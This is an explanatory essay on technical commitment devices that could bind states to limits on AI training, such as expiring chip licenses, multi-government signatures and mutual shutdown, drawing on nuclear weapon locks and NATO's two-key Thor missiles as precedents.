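# Technical devices that could bind states to limits on AI

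## Why checking a promise is not the same as being bound by it

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it damaging, slow or impossible for a party to break its own promise. Researchers have proposed such devices for agreements between states on artificial intelligence because inspection, the usual tool of arms control, can reveal a breach but cannot stop one. Most proposals act on AI chips, the processors that datacenters use to train and run large AI models. Chips might stop working without a renewed license, or start a large computation only after several governments had signed their approval. Rival states might be able to shut down each other's datacenters, or might keep their chips on territory they do not control.

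Suppose that two states, A and B, each promise not to carry out any AI training run (the computation that produces or improves a model) above a fixed amount of compute, or processing power. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps of a computer. Inspectors work in both states' datacenters. The inspectors in A find a run well above the limit and report it to B within hours, but the run continues. B can protest, impose sanctions, begin an oversized run of its own or threaten force, but nothing in the agreement can stop A's machines, and A will have weighed B's likely reactions before starting the run.

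The inspectors provide verification, which means finding out whether a party is keeping its promise. Enforcement means preventing or punishing a breach, and the agreement between A and B leaves B to decide on that afterwards. A commitment device would arrange enforcement beforehand, with A's consent, while A still has reason to give it.

The same hardware can be used to check a promise or to enforce it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-protected processor, the FlexHEG, that sits between an AI chip and the outside world. Its owner could configure it only to issue proofs about what the chip has computed, for example that a model's training stayed below a given number of FLOP. It could also block any computation that breaks an agreed set of rules. If a state's chips only issue proofs, the state can still break its promise,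 although its rival will find out.

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects to gain more from the breach than he loses by its consequences. The following year he asked what should happen after detection, and Roberts (2001) returned to his answers in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. In the mildest military response, the injured state drops its own cap, which restores the situation that would have existed without the agreement. Iklé thought this a poor deterrent, since a violator comes out ahead if he escapes notice and is no worse off than before if he is caught. A punitive response goes further, but the injured state has to bear higher military spending and a sharper arms race, so the violator may bet that it will not respond this way.

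The record since then is better than Iklé expected. By Roberts's count, the United States joined more than thirty arms control measures in those four decades. Many states complied with them, and international bodies gained ways to apply pressure that Iklé had not foreseen. But some governments signed intending to cheat, and American allies often found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. Inspection deters cheating when the injured side can respond before the violator has benefited, and when the response does the violator more harm than the breach does it good. Both conditions are doubtful with AI, because a training run may finish while B is still gathering a coalition, and the finished model is a file that A keeps whatever sanctions follow.

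### The commitment problem

The theory of war gives a reason to doubt that better information would make states trust each other enough to keep a bargain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is destructive and some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off. He found two convincing answers. One is that states hide their strength and resolve from each other and have reasons to misrepresent them. The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have reason to break it, and both know this. In the commitment problems that Fearon analyzed, the states have no secrets and understand each other's motives perfectly. Their distrust comes from their incentives, so inspectors could not remove it by uncovering more information.

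Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Both would therefore accept a bargain to keep the peace, but without a sheriff neither can credibly promise to honor it. People who expect to deal with each other again usually have a reason to resist such temptations, since cooperating now protects their future dealings. That reason is missing here because a man who has been shot dead cannot retaliate.

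Time can produce the same trouble. If A is growing stronger, A would like to promise B that it will not exploit its strength later, and B has no reason to believe it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that Fearon's cases share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In the simplest version two states dispute a territory that yields benefits year after year. Let Δ be the expected rise in A's chance of winning a war and d the share of the benefits that a war would destroy. If both sides care enough about the future, B prefers to fight now whenever

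Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is roughly what B gains by fighting before the shift instead of after it, and the right side is what the fighting destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2), the threshold for Δ is 0.25, so an expected rise in A's chances from 40 percent to anything above 65 percent is enough to make B prefer war. A cannot prevent this with concessions, because it can hand over at most everything at stake today, and B has no reason to believe a promise about later years if A could do better by force than by keeping it.

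A training cap would limit such a shift in power only while both sides respect it, and if a stronger model could bring a decisive advantage, each side has a reason to break the cap first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's scheme to this rivalry, treats commitment problems as the larger of his two dangers. The strength of the incentive to defect depends on how much a breach can gain. If a secret training run brings a lead of only some months that the other side can make up, the two states will face the same choice again, and inspection backed by the threat of ending the agreement may be enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it far from clear that AI could give a state a decisive advantage at all. They add that the fear of such an advantage may be enough to move a rival to preventive action, although analysts disagree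 widely about how likely that is.

Fearon also noted that a rising state can have an interest in giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since doing so may avoid an attack. He pointed to the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals comparable gains. A rising state in this position needs a way to make its restraint believable.

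### The use of being bound

A state may want fewer options. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher convinces nobody. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 should he pay more, the statement becomes true. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

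A buyer uses his commitment against the seller, but a promise also benefits the party that receives it. Schelling's example was the legal "right" of corporations to be sued. Companies don't want to be sued, but no one would lend money to a company that couldn't be. Schelling was just as interested in people who cannot bind themselves. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may gladly promise silence, yet they may find no way to make that promise binding.

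When a promise is not enough, the parties can change their situation so that breaking it becomes harder or less attractive. Schelling suggested that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless. In earlier times, countries exchanged hostages, a practice he returned to decades later in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993). A time lock on a bank vault works in a similar way, because robbers gain nothing by threatening a manager who cannot open the door. Likewise, a government that could not lift a training cap on its own could tell generals or companies pressing it to do so that it lacked the power.

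Schelling also noted that the seller of the house can get around such an arrangement by paying the man who took the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. A commitment holds only as long as whoever can undo it refuses to. The strength of a lock on AI chips therefore depends on who holds the key and what offers or threats might persuade them to use it.

### Five ways to make a promise believable

Patell and Guest sort the available methods into five types. They consider a one-sided promise by the United States not to use a decisive AI advantage to threaten the survival of other states. Under a two-sided cap, a state is first tempted to gain the lead rather than use it, and its rival may still have time to respond, but the losses and gains can be compared in much the same way.

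Tying hands means arranging a penalty that applies only if the promise is broken, as when a president makes a public pledge and would lose face by going back on it. Sunk costs are paid at once and lost whatever happens later, such as the expense of mobilizing troops in a crisis. Installment costs are also unconditional but come later, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are paid up front and recovered if the promise is kept, like a deposit with a third party, which could consist of AI chips (compute escrow). Foreclosure guarantees remove the forbidden option altogether, most plainly in Schelling's example of the useless island.

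A numerical example based on Patell and Guest's model shows why sunk costs fail. Suppose a preventive war would cost A 10, and dominating B would be worth 100 to an aggressive government in A and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government will pay up to 10 to convince B of its good intentions, since that is what the war would cost it. An aggressive government will pay up to 110, because calming B avoids the war and preserves its chance of dominance. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government is therefore far too high for the restrained one, so B learns nothing about A's intentions from seeing it pay. Once the money is spent, it also has no effect on what A does next. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

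Suppose instead that A forfeits 100 or more, but only if it breaks its word. Even the aggressive government then gains nothing from a breach, and the restrained one forfeits nothing, so B no longer needs to know which kind of government it is dealing with. This is an advantage over any reassurance based on present intentions, because governments change. Patell and Guest calculate that the highest risk of such a change B can tolerate is its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss under domination. If these losses are 10 and 100, B will attack even a restrained government when the chance of it turning aggressive is above one in ten.

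A forfeit of that size is hard to find. Reputation is probably worth too little, and it is worth even less to a state so strong that it no longer depends on others. Money may also be inadequate, since a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest do not think that every promise must meet the full test. A rival who is unsure whether a decisive advantage exists, or whether A would abuse it, may need only some added confidence to decide against war.

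Foreclosure avoids the problem of price, so it looks like the strongest of the five, but it brings back the need for inspection. B must be sure that the lock works and that A has no powerful AI systems outside it, which may require tracking large amounts of compute across A's territory. Commitment devices therefore do not replace verification. They can, however, change the position of a state that its rival has already caught or is about to catch.

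### Why compute is the point of control

Schelling observed that parties to a bargain often cannot see what they care about, so they have to write the terms around something they can see. Employers, for example, pay salesmen by sales because they cannot measure effort. States worried about AI care about what models can do, which is hard to define and harder to measure from outside. Training compute is an imperfect stand-in that both inspectors and chips can count.

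AI chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone with access can copy a trained model onto a few drives, and people can pass on a better training method in conversation. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers and buyers, and the largest training runs need many thousands of them in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. Few firms make them. Nvidia designs the largest share, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. If a handful of companies adopted a feature, it would reach most new AI chips outside China.

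In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building on this with an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and datacenters. They concede that small amounts of compute would escape registration but think this would probably not matter for governing the most powerful models. No registry would stop a fixed cap in FLOP from growing looser every year, because as training methods improve, the same amount of compute yields a more capable model. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states to monitor and renegotiate their technical thresholds.

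### Signatures and keys

A chip that accepts permissions only from certain governments needs a way to tell them from forgeries, and digital signatures provide it. A government generates two linked numbers. It keeps one secret, the signing key, and publishes the other, which the manufacturer can store in every chip. To approve a message, such as one allowing a particular chip to run until March 1, the government puts the message and the signing key through a formula that produces a long number, the signature. The chip uses the public number to check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes even one digit of the date, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly work out the signing key from the public number or produce a valid signature without the key, so anyone can deliver the permission over any connection. But a signature proves only that somebody used the key, so a thief who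 steals it can also sign messages. Several parties can share the power to approve through a k-of-n signature, which is valid only if at least k of the n key holders take part.

Devices can also send signed messages. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, each device signs reports about its work with its own key, and an attempt to open the enclosure erases that key.

Four devices use these elements. Expiring licenses and joint approval of training runs come close to foreclosure, at least on chips that have the lock. Mutual shutdown ties a state's hands with a physical penalty instead of a loss of face, and chips on foreign soil serve as a deposit.

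| Device | What is held | By whom | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with expiring licenses | The signing key for new licenses | The state or body that issues them | The issuer withholds the next license; the chips slow down or stop when the current one runs out |
| Training runs that need several governments' signatures | One signing key per government | The approving states | Locked chips do not start an unapproved run; the violator has to find chips without the lock |
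| Mutual shutdown powers | The means to switch off the other side's chips | Each rival | The injured state switches off the violator's chips and risks the same in return |
| Computing centers under joint or foreign control | The chips themselves | The host state or a joint operator | The holder cuts off access, or seizes or destroys the chips |

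## Nuclear weapon locks and NATO's two-key missiles

Governments have already fitted nuclear weapons with locks whose keys someone else holds. A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs in the early 1960s for weapons it had stationed with its NATO allies in Europe. In the same years, the United States and Britain shared a force of missiles that neither government was supposed to be able to fire alone. These are the closest working precedents for locks on AI chips, but their designers worried about allies, officers and thieves, and hardly at all about holding their own government to a promise.

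### Custody in Europe

American law required nuclear weapons to stay in American possession. According to PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), the United States began in 1957 to supply allies with missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and with kits that let their fighter-bombers carry atomic bombs. Agreements with the Netherlands, Italy, West Germany and others left the warheads and bombs in American custody.

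In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, went to see how this custody worked in practice. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University quotes an account of the trip in his history of the locks. A German or Turkish aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs stood on the runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

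According to the transcript of a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, called the arrangement "token custody" and warned of unstable governments, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebels might seize the weapons. Gunmen had recently fired on President de Gaulle's car, and Holifield wondered who might come to power in France after him. Agnew had proposed an electronic lock with the master control held by Americans.

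President Kennedy ordered such locks on June 6, 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether they were meant for allied or American forces. An attached memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four possible purposes for a lock, in rising order of difficulty. It could stop one deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle, or make weapons useless to a group or foreign power that had seized them. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against an individual and would deter troops. Making seized weapons useless would require them to destroy themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed such weapons yet.

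The committee had asked for locks only on weapons in allied hands. It saw no need for them in purely American units, where they might cause delay. Holifield complained that officials insisted on treating all NATO forces alike. Officials had recently withdrawn two-stage weapons from some American units because they had decided not to assign such weapons to allied units. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces, objected that if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut communications, American troops might be left with weapons they could not fire. He warned that a lock introduced in haste could in effect disarm them. His concern was plausible, since the committee had found that one base relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

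### How the locks work

The simplest locks were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later ones had four, so that two people could each know half the combination. Some covered the socket for a part the weapon needed to fire. For missiles and bombs, engineers built electromechanical switches that kept the arming circuits disconnected until crews entered a code through a portable device or, with later bombs, from the cockpit.

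Later PALs limit the number of attempts so that a thief cannot find a short code by trying every number. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if a lock allowed ten attempts before disabling the weapon, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. According to Bellovin, the later models could also accept several codes with different functions. One might unlock a whole group of weapons with a single transmission, another might be used for training, and others might disarm or disable a weapon. The most recent type he describes uses a twelve-digit code.

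Someone who can't guess the code may try to bypass the lock. That was relatively easy with the first PALs, which engineers had attached to the weapon's wiring. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and set out to make the weapon useless if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this worked. Designers then buried the PAL deep inside the weapon and wrapped it, or the entire weapon, in a protective skin. Piercing the skin does damage that only a weapons plant can repair. Two specialists whom Bellovin cites wrote in 1987 that not even a thief with a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could set off such a weapon without its code. Outsiders cannot check this because the designs are secret. An admiral testifying to Congress in 1976 claimed only that PALs reduced the probability of an unauthorized detonation.

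Installation took much longer than Kennedy's advisers had planned. Wiesner's memorandum gave August 1964 as the completion date for the whole program, which was to cost about $23 million. In 1974, when two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) fought, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller weapons in the region still had no PALs. Completing the work took until about 1976, and even in 1981 roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks. The armed forces had resisted the locks for years. Bellovin writes that they changed their minds because locks let them scatter their weapons in a crisis, to protect them from attack, without losing control over their use.

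### Two keys for Thor, one owner for the B61

Between 1959 and 1963 Britain's Royal Air Force operated up to sixty American Thor missiles, each with a 1,500-mile range and a 1.44-megaton warhead. Under the agreement in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain owned and manned the missiles, the United States kept full ownership, custody and control of the warheads, and a launch required a joint decision by the two governments.

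*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how this worked at the launch site. Orders came down two separate chains of command, one British and one American. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Britain could therefore keep the missile on the ground, the United States could keep the warhead unarmed, and neither could use the missile for a nuclear strike without the other.

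In practice the British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American serviceman took part in a launch, so the Americans could hardly have fired a Thor over British objections. The American veto depended on that man's key because the Thors never had PALs, and Twigge and Scott do not rule out that British crews could have armed the missiles by themselves in a crisis. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed one when he leaned on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

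Pressure to have the missiles ready quickly further weakened American custody. The two governments first planned to store the warheads apart from the missiles, which would have been a second physical barrier. But fetching and fitting the warheads would have taken 24 hours from the main bases and 57 hours from the central store, and British intelligence expected no more than a day's warning of a heavy Soviet attack. With its warhead already fitted, a missile could be ready in 15 minutes. In May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently, although Secretary of State Christian Herter had been advised that the only real American control would then be one of the two firing keys, and that Britain could claim custody on the same grounds.

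The Thors are long gone, but the United States still keeps nuclear bombs in Europe. China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026) puts the number at about 100 B61-12 bombs, at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Several allies provide aircraft that can carry them, but NATO says the United States retains "absolute control and custody" of the bombs. People sometimes call this a dual-key system, but it has no second key like the Thor's. An ally cannot use the bombs without American permission, whereas American aircraft can still carry them if an ally refuses to fly. That refusal is a serious political obstacle, especially if the bombs are on the ally's soil, but no device in the bomb enforces it. The United States has discussed extending the arrangement to more countries, although *US may consider placing nukes in Poland,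 Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) relayed that no agreement was imminent.

### The Minuteman zeros

A lock does little good if the people it is meant to stop know the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, alleged in a 2004 essay that the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its Minuteman intercontinental missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about a delayed launch than about an unauthorized one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that when members of Congress asked about this, the Pentagon denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

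Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 technical manual, the eight code dials in a launch control center were normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist required the crew to turn a switch that enabled the missiles, but had no step for entering a code. That step first appears in the March 1978 edition, which required crews to dial in a code they received with the launch order. According to its official history for 1977, the Strategic Air Command made the change because it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. To make this safe, it had to end the center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the center.

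The documents confirm Blair's main point. The Pentagon's denial may still be correct in a narrow sense, because the 1973 manual describes how turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. The zeros may have been a dial setting that released a stored code rather than the code itself. Either way, the crews had that code within reach until 1977, and only procedures, such as the rule that two people had to be present, stopped them from misusing it.

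The case is weaker as evidence of defiance. Kennedy's 1962 order applied to weapons in NATO commands, and the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on PALs for these missiles until a feasibility report was ready. The Air Force therefore did not disobey the order, even if it ignored its spirit. The episode does fit Lemnitzer's objection and the slow progress in Europe. Military organizations that had to be ready within minutes treated locks as a hazard, and accepted them when they got something in return, such as the freedom to disperse weapons or run shifts with fewer crews.

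### Warheads in Ukraine, codes in Moscow

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, some on intercontinental missiles and others for heavy bombers. Under an agreement the successor states signed in Minsk that month, the Russian president needed the agreement of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to use these weapons. This gave Ukraine a formal veto, but it had no dependable technical means of blocking a Russian launch order. It also could not launch the missiles itself, because the launch codes and the central command system stayed in Moscow. The Ukrainian government took over the administration of the forces on its territory and sought a way to prevent a launch.

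It is unclear how long the codes would have kept Ukraine from using the weapons. Ukrainian industry had built some of the missiles and much of their control equipment, and analysts at the time thought that Ukrainian engineers might replace or bypass the controls, perhaps in a year or more. Little is publicly known about the Soviet locks. Bellovin cites one author who wrote that the Soviets relied on people watching other people, and a former Soviet general who implied that they also had technical controls.

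Ukraine gave the warheads up, so nobody found out whether it could have used them without Moscow's codes. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia in return for nuclear fuel and security assurances, and the last ones left in 1996. Moscow's control of the codes had denied Ukraine an arsenal ready for use while the three governments negotiated. But it had not returned any warheads to Russia, and Ukraine could bargain with the ones it held.

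### What carries over to AI chips

PALs leave the state that owns them as free to use its weapons as before. No member of the Cabinet can curb the president's authority to order a nuclear strike (Jacobson, 2018, *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*). The codes are there to ensure that the order really comes from the president. A president who had promised Moscow never to use the bombs in Europe could have broken that promise just as easily with PALs as without them. To make the lock a foreclosure guarantee, in Patell and Guest's sense, the president would have to give the code to someone with a reason to withhold it. No nuclear state is known to have given a rival a veto over its weapons, and the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy failed.

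Thor is a closer precedent for binding states to AI limits, because two sovereign governments each held a key that the other needed, like a k-of-n signature in which both of two holders must sign. But they were allies with a common enemy, and both wanted the missiles to work. When someone found a fault in the American lock, the manufacturer repaired it with everyone's approval. A rival state that found such a fault in a lock on its own AI chips would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

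Rivals could still share the design of a lock while each kept its own codes. The United States approached the Soviet Union about PALs as early as 1971, but the Soviets were not interested. A shared design would protect each government against its own rogue officers or companies, but it could not assure either government about the other's decisions.

AI chips differ from nuclear weapons technically as much as politically. A PAL only has to recognize a code, whatever the bomb is for. AI chips are general-purpose, so a lock that permits weather forecasts and customer service but forbids an oversized training run has to distinguish between kinds of computation. There are also far more chips than bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* shows that, until recently, changing the codes of a Minuteman missile meant visiting the launch site, which could take up to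 20 hours. The US Air Force completed its first remote code change across the whole missile force only in August 2024. In a datacenter with 100,000 chips, a manual visit of five minutes per chip would take more than 8,000 hours of work. The larger number also makes a flaw more dangerous, because a state that finds one in a chip lock's software may be able to unlock every chip of that design, while a thief who defeats the lock on a stolen bomb has only one bomb.

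A state trying to unlock its own AI chips also has more time than someone who steals a bomb. The lock on a stolen bomb has to hold only until soldiers find and recover it, but the state can work for years in its own laboratories, with spare chips to practice on. Ukraine is a better comparison. A lock that a capable state could defeat in a year or two would still be useful if the other side noticed the attempt and could respond in that time, but it would not make a permanent promise believable.

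Some of the engineering does transfer to AI chips. Livermore chose to let an attack ruin the weapon, and the chip enclosure by Petrie and colleagues applies the same idea by erasing its key when someone opens it. Wiesner recommended building a lock into the electronics of every future weapon so that the option would always exist, and the slow work of adding locks to existing bombs supports his advice. Adding locks to AI chips that thousands of owners already have would be harder still. The Minuteman case adds the requirement that whoever runs the chips must not have the code, or anything that does the same job, on the premises. Chip owners will probably resist locks as the armed forces did, unless the locks bring them something they want, such as permission to buy chips they could not otherwise get.

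Lemnitzer's worry about lost communications is more serious for AI chips than it was for bombs. A bomb spends nearly all its life in storage, so a code that fails to arrive in peacetime disrupts nothing. A chip that stops because it lacks a code costs its owner money within minutes and may interrupt services that hospitals or banks depend on. Permission for ordinary work therefore has to reach the chip in advance and remain valid for some time. Until that permission expires, the key holder cannot stop the chip merely by refusing a renewal.

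## AI chips that stop when their license expires

A state that is breaking an agreement can keep another state's shutdown command from reaching its AI chips by disconnecting its datacenter from the internet, shielding the building against radio signals or moving the chips to a secret location. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes chips that are off by default. They work only while they have a recent permission and stop automatically when it expires. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down.

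Chips that need license renewals to keep running will stop if a violator isolates them, while chips that stop only on command would keep running. Researchers call the renewal arrangement offline licensing because a chip can check a license without a connection to the issuer. Renewals can come over a network or, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, by physical delivery.

The issuer cannot recall a license once a chip has accepted it, so the license's size determines how much a violator can still compute. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example license for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At 1.7 billion ticks per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, the license would last just under a week. In that time, 100,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform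 about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is more than twice the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. With twelve-hour licenses, the same chips could perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

A basic license turns the whole chip on or off, whatever the chip is computing, so the issuer needs evidence of a breach from inspectors or another source before it has grounds to withhold the next license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead giving each chip a budget in FLOP, so that nobody could complete a very large run without asking for more. But a datacenter can combine its chips' budgets, so if each chip has enough for a week of ordinary work, a large datacenter could use the total for a week of forbidden work instead.

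### From a random number to a halt

Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block performs some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right at a junction. The blocks work independently of each other, and each goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the block does not perform its operation.
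2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
3. The chip outputs the nonce, and its owner passes it on to the authorizer, the party that issues licenses.
4. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license that is valid only for this nonce and sends it back.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and checks that the license matches the nonce.
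6. If the license is valid, the block raises its usage allowance by a set amount and begins to work.
7. Every operation lowers the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops, and the chip's computations fail until a new license arrives.

Petrie leaves open whether the authorizer is a national regulator or a group of states.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing a valid license. It also makes hoarding harder, because he cannot collect licenses for random nonces that the blocks have not yet produced. He could build up a large allowance only if the authorizer signed licenses faster than the chips used them, and he would lose that allowance whenever the power went off.

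The blocks count operations rather than hours, so they need no trustworthy clock, and the owner gains nothing by setting a clock back. But the authorizer cannot specify the date when the chips will stop, because a chip that sits idle with its power on keeps its allowance for later.

The public key built into the chip is not secret, so an attacker who opens the chip and reads the key learns nothing useful. However, nobody can replace the key in a finished chip, so a thief with the matching signing key could license every chip that carries the public key for as long as those chips last. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and dividing the power to sign among several parties.

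### What the blocks would cost

The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built one with fewer than 9,000 logic gates for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. At four transistors per gate, that is under 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

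Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that defenses against induced errors and against eavesdropping on a chip's power use take up considerable space. The blocks in the main design hold no secret for an eavesdropper to learn, so they need no defense against eavesdropping, but they would still need circuits that detect induced errors. Even if the defenses tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would occupy only 1.5 percent of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout without slowing the chip may be harder, and Petrie acknowledges that this could complicate the physical design.

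The nonce works only if a block practically never produces a number for which the owner already has a license. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. Petrie puts the number of licenses issued over five years at about 36 trillion, but the factors given (1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses per block per day) multiply to only 3.65 trillion. The printed total would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance that a new nonce matches an old one is negligible either way, at about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup> with the smaller total and 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> with the larger. With the larger total, someone who could draw a billion nonces per second would wait around 300 million years for a match.

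These odds assume that the numbers are random. If tampering reduced a generator's output to a trillion different values, old licenses would cover most of them. Petrie defends against this by combining several sources of randomness within each block.

An authorizer issuing two licenses per block per day to a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would have to sign about 230,000 licenses per second. Computers can manage this, but the signing keys would have to be kept on machines that run day and night, where they are harder to protect than in a vault. A design that licensed whole chips instead of blocks, still twice a day, would need only about 23 signatures per second.

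### Firmware first, hardware later

Petrie's much simpler 2024 design put the lock in the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, so a manufacturer could add the lock to chips it had already sold. When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a stored license with the chip's ID number, a valid signature and a higher serial number than any license used before. It records the serial number, counts clock cycles and halts the chip when the license is used up.

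This requires three security features. The chip must run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, reject older versions that lack the lock, and record used licenses in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has all three, but they do not show how much of this memory is free. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are unused. If each license used up one bit, 100 bits would allow one license every 18 days over a five-year chip life. The shortage of memory would force the issuer to grant long licenses, so a violator could keep computing for longer after a breach.

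Serial numbers also protect less well against hoarding than nonces do, because an owner can request the next several licenses and save them. Under Petrie's proposal, the regulator would issue more licenses only after the chips reported, in messages signed with their own keys, that they had used the old ones. Another weakness is that anyone who can sign firmware for the manufacturer can remove the lock, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. The other parties to an agreement would therefore have to trust that company and the government it answers to.

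In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed a version that builds the lock into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this design into licenses, meters and throttles. The meter could measure clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations or the data that a chip exchanges with its memory and with other chips. Traffic between chips is a sign that work is spread over many of them, as it is in large training runs. Measuring several quantities would let the chip detect tampering when the measurements are inconsistent, and would let regulators change the limit if AI came to depend on different resources.

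When a license expires, RAND's throttle reduces the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping it. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, and a training run that normally takes three months would take 25 years. This would effectively halt large-scale training but still let the owner run small jobs.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated a milder slowdown, in which an Nvidia A100 limits its own access to memory. Cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second. The effect depended on the task. Shrinking the cache, the fast memory that the chip's cores share, badly slowed the processing of a prompt but had almost no effect on generating the answer, while slowing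 the cache did the reverse. They tested running AI models, not training them, and were concerned with misbehaving AI systems rather than states. Their throttle could serve as a warning before a full stop, but a state whose chips kept a fifth of their speed could make up the loss by waiting longer or using five times as many chips.

| Version | What it needs | Estimated time | Adversary it is meant to resist |
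|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware license (Petrie, 2024) | Existing chips with signed firmware, protection against older versions and some memory the owner cannot rewrite | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, up to 12 until use | Thieves, smugglers and owners who cannot alter thousands of chips by hand |
| Offline licensing (RAND, 2024) | Protected meters, license checks and throttles in the chip | 18 months to 4 years for mechanisms of this type | Buyers and resellers who evade export controls |
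| Embedded blocks (Petrie, 2025) | A new chip design with thousands of security blocks | 2 to 4 years, by Petrie's earlier estimate for a hardware version | A secret non-state project with about $1 billion; ideally also a state |

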